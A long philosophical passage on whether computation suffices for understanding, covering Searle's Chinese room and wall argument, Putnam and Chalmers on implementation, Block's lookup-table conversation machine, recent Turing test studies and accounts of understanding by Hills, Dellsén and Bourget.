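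Searle uses carburettors to draw the contrast that Maudlin drew with mousetraps. Cognitive scientists say that you could make a computer out of pigeons, but nobody says that about a carburettor. Searle thinks they can say this only because anything counts as a computer if someone can assign the right 0s and 1s to it. This causes no difficulty for an ordinary computer, because the user assigns them and so acts as the homunculus. But if the brain is a computer, Searle asks who its user is. The vision scientist David Marr had described sight as a process that turns a flat pattern on the retina into a three-dimensional description of the world, and Searle asks who reads the description. A physicist can calculate how far a nail will go into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood, but the nail itself doesn't calculate anything.

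According to Searle, Dennett's army of idiots always leaves out one homunculus, the one who stands outside and for whom the idiots' marks are symbols. The hall differs from an electronic computer running the same program because its members read the slips as 1s and 0s, so the marks are symbols to someone inside it. But knowing that the marks are 1s and 0s doesn't help anyone understand Chinese.

### A wall that runs WordStar

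Searle argues that, by the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time. The wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements has the same structure as the program. By the same definition, a big enough wall is running every program, including any that the brain runs.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a proof of something similar in 1988 for finite automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for what state comes next. Putnam argued that every ordinary open system, meaning any object that its surroundings can affect, realises every such automaton. *Computation implementation cognition* illustrates this with an automaton that has no inputs or outputs and goes through the states ABABABA.

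We can find this automaton in a rock by watching the rock for seven minutes. Its surroundings are always changing it slightly, so its complete physical state is different each minute. We can call these states 1 to 7, and define A as "state 1, 3, 5 or 7" and B as "state 2, 4 or 6". The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, and the laws of physics take it from each state to the next. To get AABBAAB instead, we could define A as "state 1, 2, 5 or 6" and B as "state 3, 4 or 7".

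If this counts as running a program, functionalism has a serious problem. A functionalist who thinks the right organisation is enough for a mind would have to say that the rock has a mind. She would also have to say that each human brain has every possible organisation at once, and so every possible mind.

### What would have happened otherwise

David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher, answered that an object has to do more than this to run a program. In *On implementing a computation* (1994), he proposed that the causal structure of the physical system must mirror the formal structure of the computation. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), he applied this idea to Putnam's proof. Like Maudlin, he counted what a system would have done as well as what it did, so the mapping from physical states to computational ones must also hold for states the system was never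 in. Putnam's definitions of A and B cover only what the rock did in seven particular minutes, not what it would have done if it had started differently.

That condition isn't enough by itself. Suppose the rock contains a clock that never stops and a dial that stays where someone sets it. For any automaton without inputs, let each dial position stand for a different starting state, and let each combination of dial position and time stand for the state the automaton would have reached by then. This mapping works for every starting state, although the rock does nothing except keep time.

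Chalmers therefore works with automata whose states have several parts, like the bits in a computer's memory. Each variable in the program must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the program requires. The clock and the dial fail this test because they match the program only through how we define their states.

The nine adders pass this test. Each person's answer is a separate variable, and anyone can test the connections by handing out different slips. If the group has just added 1 + 1 + 1 and the organiser changes C to 0, persons 7 and 8 change their answers and the other seven keep theirs. The result changes from 11 to 10, as it should. With eight possible sets of inputs and nine people, the mapping contains 72 claims about who will answer what. All are true, and 63 concern sums the group hasn't just done.

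To find the same adder in the wall, we would have to choose a patch of plaster for each input and each person, and decide which of its states count as a 1. This is easy for a single sum, because we can make the choice fit what the patches did. But the same choice then has to work for every other sum. If the patch for C had been in its other state, the patches for persons 7 and 8 would have had to change while the others stayed the same. If each patch had an even chance of being right each time, the wall would get all 63 remaining answers right about once in nine billion billion attempts.

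A wall has so many molecules that some set of patches might manage even to add three bits. Chalmers can accept this, since adding three bits doesn't take a mind. But the wall has no realistic chance of running WordStar, because a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory has more than half a million bits, and the mapping would have to be right about each of them for every state the memory could be in.

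The computer scientist Mark Bishop tried to rescue part of Putnam's result. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends the weaker claim that any open system goes through the same steps as a given program on one particular run over a limited time. Bishop doesn't think that events which never happened can make the difference Chalmers needs. His argument has some force for consciousness, because it is strange to think that whether something hurts now could depend on what would have happened with a different input. It has much less force for understanding, because someone who could only ever have said "forty-eight" would not understand multiplication, even if that was the right answer to the question she was asked. The teacher asked about six nines to find out what the pupils would do with a question they hadn't yet met.

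Searle had already conceded much of this. He thought that a stricter definition of computation, one that required causal relations among the program's states, would probably stop the wall from running WordStar. He also accepted that scientists might find a pattern of events in his brain that matched a program on his computer, but he denied that the brain would be computing. He compared this to finding natural objects shaped like chairs, which would function as chairs only for someone who used them that way.

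A functionalist can give up the word "computation" to Searle. She claims that a mind depends on a causal pattern, and if Chalmers is right, the pattern is there whether or not anyone treats it as a computation. Searle replies that a shared pattern explains nothing. His word processor simulates a typewriter, yet nobody thinks that typewriters work by running word-processing programs. But a typewriter resembles the program only in what appears on the page. Its levers don't correspond to the program's variables, so it would fail Chalmers's test and is a poor comparison for a brain that passed.

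Searle could still insist that the pattern allows more than one reading. The same nine people follow NAND on one reading of their slips and NOR on another, and Chalmers's conditions allow both. Searle could also return to the Chinese room, which he describes as a separate argument. In 1980 he assumed that computers have syntax and denied that syntax is enough for meaning. If Chalmers has shown that a machine's syntax doesn't depend on an observer, he has only restored that assumption. The nine people would pass the same slips if nobody was watching, but Searle can still say that the slips represent a sum only to the people who set it.

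## Why correct answers do not settle whether there is understanding

The nine adders work out each sum they receive, but an organiser could get the same results from a hall where people only look up answers. She writes every possible sum on its own card, with the answer underneath, and gives each person one card. When someone reads out a sum, the person with that card hands in the answer. For three binary digits this takes eight people, one fewer than the adders. For two 32-bit numbers it takes about 18 billion billion people, whereas working out the sum takes 288. Someone outside who saw only the answers could not tell which kind of hall had produced them.

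### A machine that looks up what to say next

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined the same trick for conversation. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator answers, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and prints the fourth. To make the replies sound like one person's, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

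The list is finite, because English has a finite number of words and nobody can type very many of them in an hour, but it is enormous. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10<sup>4</sup> choices for the first word, 10<sup>8</sup> for the first two and 10<sup>80</sup> for the first twenty, which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of those strings are gibberish. Block uses the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of twenty words, and assumes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense, a figure he admits is arbitrary. If an hour's conversation has a hundred such sentences, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations.

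The programmers could save space by storing shared openings only once, as a tree that branches wherever the interrogator has a choice. If the interrogator types fifty of the hundred sentences and the programmers write one reply to each, there are 10<sup>750</sup> paths through the tree. This saves a vast amount of space, but the tree is still far too large to store.

Block's machine could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, yet he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He concludes that sensible conversation is not enough for intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than somebody else. Sensible conversation is not enough for understanding either. Block mentions a person who understands only English but memorises replies in Chinese, which could be perfect.

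He had first made the opposing view as strong as he could. He removed the human judge from Turing's test, since a judge might be gullible or prejudiced against machines, and assumed that we can tell which replies are sensible. He also required only the capacity to give such replies, so that a paralysed person would qualify. The machine still passes, and the only evidence that it doesn't understand is how it works inside.

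Block's argument allows that a thing could think without working as we do inside. He describes Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychology works quite differently from ours, and he would call them intelligent. His machine would be unintelligent even if people hadn't written its replies. An identical machine that came together by a cosmic accident would be just as stupid, because it would still only search a list.

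### Whether an impossible machine proves anything

Nobody could build this machine, but Block answers that his argument doesn't require it, because he is attacking a definition. If someone claims that intelligence is simply the capacity to converse sensibly, a machine that converses sensibly without intelligence refutes the claim, even if it could never exist. He also suggests ways to make the machine less impossible. In a universe where matter was infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a head, with electron-sized clerks doing the recording. He also proposes limiting the test to Basic English, which has 850 words, but that only reduces the number of twenty-word strings from 10<sup>80</sup> to about 4 × 10<sup>58</sup>, which is still far too many. His better suggestion is to copy an ordinary person, who gets bored, misreads questions and rambles, because a small tree and a bag of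 tricks might be enough for that.

Dennett raised a different objection in 1978, in response to an early version of the paper. A look-up machine needs many times more storage for every extra sentence, and Dennett would count sensible conversation as intelligence only if the system avoids this kind of growth. Block replies that this is a condition on how the system produces its answers, so anyone who adds it accepts that answers alone are not enough.

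Block is right about the definition. But people who rely on answers usually treat them as evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends a great deal on the fact that his machine is impossible. Nothing in our universe could talk sensibly for an hour about whatever we like by looking up whole conversations, so if something can talk that well, its answers are some evidence of how it works inside. The teacher reasons this way when she asks for six nines and assumes that a pupil who answers correctly has probably worked it out, unless someone at home has already taught it to her.

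### A rule book that can do any sum

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, applies similar reasoning to the rule book in the Chinese room. Chinese has a name for every whole number, so there are infinitely many sums someone could ask for in Chinese. A table with an entry for each would be infinitely long, but the book is finite. A book that gets all the sums right must therefore contain a general method, such as adding in columns and carrying.

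The argument is valid, but passing for a Chinese speaker doesn't require getting all the sums right. Nobody can ask infinitely many questions in an hour, and a person given two 1,000-digit numbers would refuse to add them. But the argument also works with a finite number of sums. Two twenty-digit numbers fit on one typed line, and a table would need an entry for each of the roughly 10<sup>40</sup> pairs of numbers up to that length. With nine people for each binary column, 603 people could do any of these sums in 67 columns, plus some others to convert the numbers. If a book of ordinary size reliably answers such questions, it does not work as a plain table.

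Choi thinks the same reasoning covers geography, history and every other open-ended subject, since there are infinitely many questions about those too. The reasoning is weaker there, because a sum has one right answer and a vague reply fails, while in small talk one vague reply can serve for thousands of remarks. A book could therefore have a real method for sums and little more than tricks for the rest.

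Being able to use a method is also different from understanding why it works. A third pupil might have learnt to add in columns. She is not a reciter, because she can add numbers of any length, but she can't explain why she carries the 1. Many adults can do long division without knowing why it works.

Choi's definition of knowing would include her. A system knows a subject if its description stays the same length while the number of independent answers it gives grows without limit, and it memorises if the description gets longer as it gives more answers. Choi also proposes scoring a system by dividing the logarithm of the number of independent answers by the length of the description in bits. A Block-style table for conversations of a hundred words has 10<sup>400</sup> entries and takes up about 10<sup>403</sup> bits, so it scores around 10<sup>−400</sup>.

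Choi's definition has the strange consequence that reorganising the adders could give them knowledge of addition as a group, even though none of them has learnt anything. When the organiser seats nine people for each column, longer numbers need more people, and Choi says that a circuit like this computes sums without knowing addition. But the organiser could keep one group of nine, with the same cards, and give them the columns one after another, adding a few people to hold the carried digit in between. This group could add numbers of any length, so by Choi's definition it would know addition. The definition separates a general method from a list well, but it doesn't separate the third pupil from the classmate who can explain carrying with counters.

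Choi sets consciousness aside and leaves understanding for separate treatment, but argues that wherever we can specify which answers are correct, meaning requires only the right arrangement of symbols. Searle would reply that whoever specifies which slips are correct has already decided which numbers the slips stand for.

### How far the answers now go

A program that relies on simple tricks can do surprisingly well. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitates a psychiatrist by looking for key words and giving stock replies. Block reports that if you say everybody laughs at you, it may reply, "Who in particular are you thinking of?" If it finds no key word, it may go back to an earlier sentence that contained "my". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

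Jones and Bergen (2026) used ELIZA as the baseline in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Interrogators exchanged messages with a person and a program side by side for five minutes, then had to choose which was the person. The participants, 126 students in San Diego and 158 people recruited through the research website Prolific, played 1,023 usable games. Some of the language models had only brief instructions to seem human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen later ran 396 fifteen-minute games with new participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

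| Program | Interrogators who took it for the human, 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, brief instructions | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, brief instructions | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, brief instructions | 21% | – |

Interrogators who guessed would choose the program as the human half the time. ELIZA's scores show that they could spot a weak program, but they chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over the real person almost three times in four. Jones and Bergen did not include Turing's own comparison, with a man pretending to be a woman. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's figures of five minutes and 70 per cent were a prediction, not a pass mark.

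The scores depend a lot on a program's manner. GPT-4o can answer far more questions than ELIZA, yet with brief instructions it did no better. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, so few games resembled Turing's viva. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a program seems rather than measuring intelligence directly.

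In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which makes up much less of the text that models learn from. Their judges had no time limit and compared ChatGPT 5.2 with another participant. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. That is too few verdicts to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart. Still, the judges were more often wrong than right when they relied on language, and many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human.

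Judges can also miss differences that are there. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed judges pairs of answers, one from a human and one from a GPT model, to questions about short stories involving deception, irony and misunderstanding. People picked out GPT-5's answers more often than chance, but less well than GPT-4's. A simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 93 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 was also a much better judge than the people were. A pass in a Turing test may therefore reflect the judge's limits more than the machine's abilities. But it would be just as wrong to conclude from a machine's punctuation that it had not understood the story.

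These programs are not Block's machine. At sixteen bits each, the 405 billion parameters of LLaMa-3.1-405B could store about 24 billion twenty-word remarks word by word, but there are 10<sup>80</sup> strings of that length. The model must produce most of its replies in some other way, and we can't tell what that way is from its score in the game.

### Being able to explain and infer

Block thought his machine lacked a certain "richness" in how it handles information, perhaps the use of general principles for learning and solving problems. He wished he could say more about this richness, and philosophers who study understanding have tried to do so.

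Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), describes understanding why something is so as a set of abilities. Someone who has them can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reasons, and give the reasons when she has only the conclusion. She can also do both in similar cases. The classmate with the counters can do this for six eights and six nines. The pupil who carries without knowing why can get the answer in new cases but can't explain it.

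An interrogator could turn every item on this list into a question for the hall, and a good enough program could answer it, as could Block's machine for an hour. If having these abilities only meant producing the right sentences, Block's machine would understand everything people can discuss in that hour. But Hills requires the person to draw the conclusion from the reasons. Block's machine never does that, because it has one line for the reasons and another for the conclusion, and only the programmers saw the connection. So if we explain understanding in terms of abilities, we also have to consider what happens inside.

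The hall could meet this demand through its organisation alone. The slips encoding the reasons would have to cause the slips encoding the conclusion, by steps that would also work if the reasons were different. People with cards can do that if the program is good enough.

Henk de Regt's account of scientific understanding sets what may seem a harder test. He thinks that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can see roughly what follows from it without calculating exactly. For instance, they can see that if someone heats a gas in a sealed box, the molecules hit the walls harder and the pressure goes up. The program could take the same short cut, even though everyone in the hall follows exact rules and each short cut would take millions of exact steps with slips.

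Accounts like these are about grasping the reasons why a claim is true, and they assume that the person already knows what the claim means. Hills's person who understands the duty to give to charity already knows what charity is. Someone who doubts that the hall's words mean anything to the hall will say that it has only printed sentences that we can read as explanations. Whether the hall could act on reasons, as well as print them, is a further question.

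### Having a model of the subject

The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that a creature might carry a small-scale model of the world in its head and use it to try out actions before taking them. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén (2020) similarly defines understanding as grasping a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what depends on what.

Suppose somebody asks the hall what would happen to the price of rice if half the harvest failed. On this account, some people's slips should stand for the harvest and others' for the price, and changing the harvest slips should change the price slips. A researcher could test this by swapping the harvest slips in the middle of a run. If the hall has a model, its later answers about prices, imports and hunger should all change to match. Block's machine would have no harvest slips to swap, because it stores every conversation about rice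 separately, with no shared record of the harvest.

Organisation can provide a structure like this. The nine adders already have a small one, since changing C changes only the answers that ought to depend on it. It is less clear that organisation can make this structure a model of rice, because the same pattern might fit wheat equally well. Dellsén also requires someone to grasp the model. A weather office's computer has a very detailed model of the atmosphere, but few people would say it understands the weather. If grasping a model required someone inside to look at it, we would again need a homunculus to explain understanding. A functionalist would say instead that a system grasps a model by using it to answer questions, make plans and explain mistakes, and that the weather computer does too little of this.

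What the model represents also matters. Block imagines a robot copy of you with a tiny man inside who speaks only Chinese and has a manual describing your psychology. When someone asks the robot in English for its favourite philosopher, the man works out from the manual that you would make the noise "Heraclitus" and makes the robot produce it. The manual contains an excellent model of you, but the man is not thinking about philosophers, and Block doubts that the robot is either.

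Yet Block says, without defending it there, that some systems of symbol-shuffling homunculi are intelligent, and that the stupid ones are those whose states don't affect one another the way our mental states do. If he is right, a hall that thinks and one that doesn't can give the same answers. This fits a little awkwardly with his Martians, who are intelligent although they process information differently from us, so the resemblance to our mental states presumably need not be close.

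### Grasping something consciously

David Bourget, in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2017), argues that inference and organisation are not enough for understanding. Someone who has never seen colours can believe that ripe tomatoes are red without fully grasping what she believes, even if she knows that red is closer to orange than to blue and draws all the right conclusions. Bourget thinks she lacks a conscious experience with the right content, and that grasping in general depends on consciousness.

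In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle held that an unconscious mental state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious. Terence Horgan (2013) goes further. He thinks the real lesson of the Chinese room is that nothing has intentionality of its own unless it has conscious states that are by their nature about things.

The people in the hall are conscious of the slips they handle and of their physical discomfort. To meet this demand, the hall as a whole would have to be conscious of what the Chinese words are about. A functionalist about consciousness could say that the right organisation would make it so. Searle would deny this, as he does for understanding. Asking the hall would not settle the question, since it would print the same answer either way.

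Bourget's example is persuasive because redness is something we experience. It is much harder to say what experience someone must have to grasp that six eights are forty-eight. A woman who reads Chinese still understands it during dreamless sleep, so understanding can require at most that she could think consciously about what the words mean. Searle's "in principle" allows for this. But for arithmetic and much else, nobody has shown that a person who could explain, apply and draw inferences from what she knew would still understand nothing without the relevant experience.

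Disagreement among these accounts would not worry Searle, because he needs only clear cases, such as his adding machine. He is right that a vague word can have clear cases, and Block's machine clearly lacks understanding on all of these accounts, but the hall is a less clear case. If it ran a program that could explain its answers, deal with new cases and keep a working model of the subject, it would have at least some grasp of grounds on Hills's account, provided its words had any content. Searle therefore needs a reason to class such a hall with the adding machine, and the Chinese room is meant to provide one.

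## The Chinese room argument, step by step

Searle tested a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory says all minds work. In 1980 he applied this test to Schank's programs, which answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger, such a program could answer that he hadn't eaten it. If the man was instead pleased with the hamburger and left a large tip, the program could answer that he had eaten it. Believers in strong AI claimed both that such a program literally understands the stories and that it explains how human beings understand them. Searle adds in a note that Schank doesn't necessarily believe either claim.

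### Inside the room

Searle imagines that he is alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and isn't sure he could tell it from Japanese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English. Some rules are for matching the second batch with the first. Others are for matching the third batch with the first two and choosing which symbols to hand back. To follow any of them, he only has to recognize the symbols by their shapes.

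| What Searle has | What the people outside call it | Its role in the hamburger case |
|---|---|---|
| First batch of Chinese | Script | What usually happens in restaurants |
| Second batch | Story | A man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out |
| Third batch | Questions | Did he eat it? |
| Rules in English | Program | Which shapes to hand back |
| Symbols he hands back | Answers | No |

Nobody tells Searle what the people outside call these things. In time he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers become so good at writing them, that his answers look just like those of a native Chinese speaker. He still doesn't know that he was given a story, or that it involved a hamburger.

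The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Readers outside find both sets of answers equally good, but he understands only the English ones, so his understanding can't consist in giving good answers. Searle also uses this comparison against the claim that the program explains human understanding. If it did, answering in English would just involve more of what he does in Chinese. He finds this incredible but admits that he hasn't shown it to be false. He is right to admit this, because he could be following rules for English without noticing.

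The rules must not let the operator rely on his own understanding. In *Notes for Chinese Room symposium* (1990), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, rules out dictionary entries and a store of facts in English, because the operator could use them to translate a question, think of an answer himself and translate it back. McCarthy also forbids the operator to decipher the Chinese as if it were a code. A program as simple as ELIZA would not be enough either, since the answers have to reflect what an educated Chinese person would know.

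No program of the time came close to this, but Searle thinks the details of the program don't matter. He goes further than Block, whose conversation machine shows only that the right output isn't enough for understanding. Block can still say that a program with a better internal organisation would understand, but Searle argues that he could follow the rules of any program by hand. If the program kept a model of the rice market and drew conclusions from it, he would have more shapes to match but still wouldn't know that any of them had to do with rice.

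### From the operator to the room

The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the argument in three steps, which in slightly different words are:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

The first step only states what strong AI claims. The philosopher Larry Hauser objects to the second step. He points out that Searle concludes he understands no Chinese because that seems obvious to him, but people might sometimes understand a language without knowing it. This objection is weak, because Searle's behavior would also show that he doesn't understand. If a note in Chinese warned him that the building was on fire, he would look up the shapes, hand back a reply and go on to the next note instead of leaving.

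The word "run" causes more trouble. Searle carries out the rules, but he needs the rule book, the symbols and a lot of paper. A believer in strong AI can say that the whole arrangement runs the program. She can also say that the understanding belongs to the process Searle is carrying out, not to him. Schank's group was inconsistent about this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, one of his papers attributes understanding to the computer in its title and to the program in its text. McCarthy thought he could refute Searle in one sentence, by saying that Searle confuses the mental qualities of one process, himself, with those of another process that he is interpreting.

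So the step from "the operator does not understand" to "nothing in the room does" is the one that needs defending. Some critics reject it because they think the whole room understands, an objection Searle called the systems reply.

The hall has no single operator, so Searle would have to argue that it doesn't understand Chinese because none of the people in it do. The same reasoning would prove that brains understand nothing, since no single neuron understands anything, and Searle rejects that conclusion. He therefore needs some principle about symbols and rules that applies to halls and computers but not to brains.

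### The three premises

Searle gave such a principle in a book in 1984. In 1990, writing for *Scientific American*, Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, presented it as the third of four "axioms". His argument against strong AI uses the first three:

1. Programs are formal, which means that they are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents, which means that they have semantics.
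3. Syntax by itself does not amount to semantics and cannot guarantee it.

It follows that a program by itself does not amount to a mind and cannot guarantee one.

The first premise comes from what a program is. The same program can run on many kinds of hardware, and its symbols can stand for whatever the user likes. Searle considers the second premise, that thoughts have contents, obvious. When he thinks about the last presidential election, words go through his mind, and they are about the election because he attaches meanings to them. He had also pointed out in 1980 that the belief that it is raining has no particular form, since people can express it in many languages. A critic could deny that anybody's thoughts have contents, but then nobody would understand Chinese, and there would be no point in asking whether the hall does.

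Most of the dispute is about the third premise. In *Could a Machine Think?*, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland (1990) complain that it is almost identical to the conclusion and already supplies 90 per cent of the support for it. They are right that the two are close, since replacing "syntax" with "programs" and "semantics" with "minds" turns the premise into the conclusion. This means that the argument depends almost entirely on the reasons for believing the third premise. The closeness isn't a mistake in itself, because the premises of a valid argument, taken together, always contain its conclusion.

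Searle says the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics is true by definition at one level, because he uses "syntax" for elements that have no meaning of their own. This shows only that syntax and semantics are different concepts, and one thing can produce another even when the concepts differ. For example, Searle believes that neurons produce thoughts, although "neuron" doesn't mean "thought".

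Searle also says that the Chinese room demonstrated the third premise. But the room shows only that the operator gets no meanings from the shapes. To reach the premise from there, Searle has to assume that nothing else in the room has them either. He needed to defend that assumption, and using the premise to defend it would be circular.

Searle has a separate argument that doesn't depend on the operator's ignorance. Suppose the operator gets bored and decides that the symbols stand for chess moves, while a woman looking in through the window takes them for stock market predictions. Searle asks whether the room is now producing Chinese meanings, chess meanings or both. He concludes that the symbols have no meaning of their own, because people can interpret them in an unlimited number of ways.

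Most of these readings would soon fail. If somebody assigned chess moves to Chinese characters at random, the next answer would probably contain an illegal move. A reading that swapped rice and wheat throughout might work for a long time, so Searle is right that shapes and rules can leave the meaning open. But that doesn't show that the room has no meanings of its own. A neuroscientist could read a Chinese woman's neural firing as chess moves while she went on thinking about rice. Searle would say that her brain gives her thoughts their content, however anyone else reads it. He then has to explain why her brain can do this when a running program can't.

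### The causal powers of the brain

Searle denies that running the right program could be enough by itself for thinking, but not because brains are alive and machines aren't. He thinks machines can think, because human beings are machines and we think. He also accepts that people could build a thinking machine by making something sufficiently like a nervous system. Other materials might work too. Martians could have minds although their brains had a different chemistry, just as something without chlorophyll might photosynthesize. In 1990 Searle wrote that it might be possible to make a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes, and that nobody yet knew. He also agrees that a digital computer can think, in the trivial sense that our brains are digital computers under some description.

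The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that two of Searle's critics, the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt, think he refuted the claim that any program that passes the Turing test must understand. They still believe that some programs understand, including programs that use sensors to learn what words refer to. Searle can allow that a machine like this might understand, as long as nobody claims that its program alone makes it understand.

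Searle calls the missing ingredient the causal powers of the brain. Since brains cause minds, anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's. Searle describes this as a trivial consequence, and later compared it to saying that an electric engine must be as powerful as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. We can say that without knowing how either engine works, and "causal powers" is likewise only a name for whatever enables a brain to produce a mind. Searle can explain some kinds of thirst, which certain neurons in the hypothalamus cause when a peptide called angiotensin II makes them fire, but he has no such account of understanding.

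Critics complain that Searle never says which causal powers he means, but he doesn't need to if he only wants to refute strong AI. A doctor who finds that a pill doesn't cure her patients knows that it lacks whatever would cure them, even if she has no idea what that is. Similarly, if the room did show that a program can run without producing understanding, the program would lack the relevant powers.

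The complaint is a good one against Searle's further claim, made in 1980, that a computer built from pebbles and a toilet roll, or from water pipes, is made of "the wrong kind of stuff" for intentionality. He can't know this unless he knows something about which powers matter. Pinker thinks the connections between neurons are what matter, because they enable the brain to process information in the right way. If so, water pipes with the right connections would have the same powers. Searle's critics often suggest the same in reply to his treatment of brain simulators, and he answers that a simulation copies only the form of what neurons do.

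Searle thinks that people accept strong AI partly because they still believe, without realising it, that the mind is separate from the body. An article in The New York Review of Books attributes to strong AI the thesis that our minds merely happen to be in our brains. Nobody would expect a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk, and Searle thinks it is just as strange to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. But some simulations do what they simulate. A simulation of a clerk multiplying six by eight also multiplies six by eight. Searle therefore has to show that understanding is more like producing milk than like multiplying. He would probably reply that even the multiplication is multiplication only for the people who read the result, which again relies on the third premise.

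### A man with a magnet

The Churchlands tested the third premise with an argument of the same form about light. Electricity and magnetism are forces. The essential property of light is luminance. Forces by themselves do not amount to luminance and are not enough to produce it. Therefore, electricity and magnetism are not enough to produce light.

They imagine someone using this argument in the 1860s against the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who had suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. To support the third premise, Maxwell's opponent describes a man in a dark room who waves a magnet up and down. If Maxwell is right, the moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves and there should be light in the room, but the room is pitch-black.

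We now know that Maxwell was right. The man's magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but he moves it about 10<sup>15</sup> times too slowly to make visible light. At one shake a second, each wave would be about 300,000 kilometres long, and no human eye could detect it. In the Churchlands' story, Maxwell can only insist that the third premise is false, that the dark room is not evidence about the nature of light, and that scientists will have to investigate whether electromagnetic waves behave as light does.

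The Churchlands think the Chinese room is equally uninformative about meaning. They agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and they don't defend strong AI. They expected AI based on symbols and rules to fail because it was bad at things brains do quickly, such as recognising objects. But they object that Searle claims to know in advance something only research could show. They mention the philosopher George Berkeley, who couldn't see how waves in the air could be sound, and people who couldn't imagine that lifeless matter might be enough for life.

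Searle answers that the two cases differ because physicists explain light by what electromagnetic waves cause, while 0s and 1s considered purely as symbols cause nothing except the next step when a machine runs the program. If the Churchlands mean the abstract symbols, scientists have nothing physical to investigate. Scientists could investigate plenty if the Churchlands mean the physics of the machine, but according to strong AI, that physics doesn't matter.

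This overlooks a possibility in Chalmers's account of computation. To run a program, a machine needs a concrete pattern of causes, but the pattern isn't tied to one material. Both voltages and people with slips of paper can have it. Strong AI could be the claim that a sufficiently complicated pattern of causes is enough for meaning. Searle may be right that it isn't, but he can't prove that by pointing out that abstract symbols have no causes and effects.

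The comparison with light still makes strong AI look better supported than it is. Maxwell calculated a speed for his waves that was close to the measured speed of light, but no theory of meaning makes a similar prediction about which patterns of slips will be about rice. The magnet example shows that we can be wrong about a room that looks dark, but it gives us no reason to think we are wrong about the Chinese room.

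### A recipe for a cake

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Chalmers attacked the same premises with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

A recipe isn't crumbly, but a cake baked from it can be. Dennett makes the same point about programs. A program on a shelf can't even add, but strong AI is about programs that are running. So we can't infer what a machine running a program will lack from the fact that the program is purely formal.

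Searle could reply that a recipe specifies its ingredients. The crumbliness comes from the flour and butter, and a baker who used sand instead would not be following the recipe. A program doesn't specify any material, so a machine made of beer cans can follow it perfectly. This is a good reply to the parody if understanding depends on the material as crumbliness does, because running a program would then not be enough for understanding. But Chalmers thinks understanding depends on the causal pattern, which every machine running the program shares. The parody therefore shows that Searle's three premises don't prove his conclusion on their own, though the conclusion could still be true.

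### Whether the argument relies on an intuition

The journal that published Searle's paper in 1980 printed more than two dozen commentaries with it, including Block's *What intuitions about homunculi don't show*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Block argued that the force of Searle's argument depends on an intuition that certain things don't think, and that we should sometimes overrule such intuitions. If science found that some robots belonged to the same natural kind as human beings, we might have to change our concept of understanding to include them.

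In *The Milk of Human Intentionality* (1980), Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a story that leads people to a conclusion by making it feel obvious. He coined the term while discussing the room with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and he was still calling the argument fallacious and misleading in 2013. Pinker describes a science fiction story in which aliens discover that human heads are full of meat and can't believe that we think. Our intuition about rule books may be as unreliable as the aliens' intuition about meat.

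Searle denies that he relies on common sense. He says the Churchlands have mistaken strong AI for the claim that computers might turn out to think. Strong AI claims that computers must think if they run the right program, because there is nothing more to thinking than running it. Searle can refute this with a single case in which the program runs and there is no understanding, so he doesn't have to show that computers never think.

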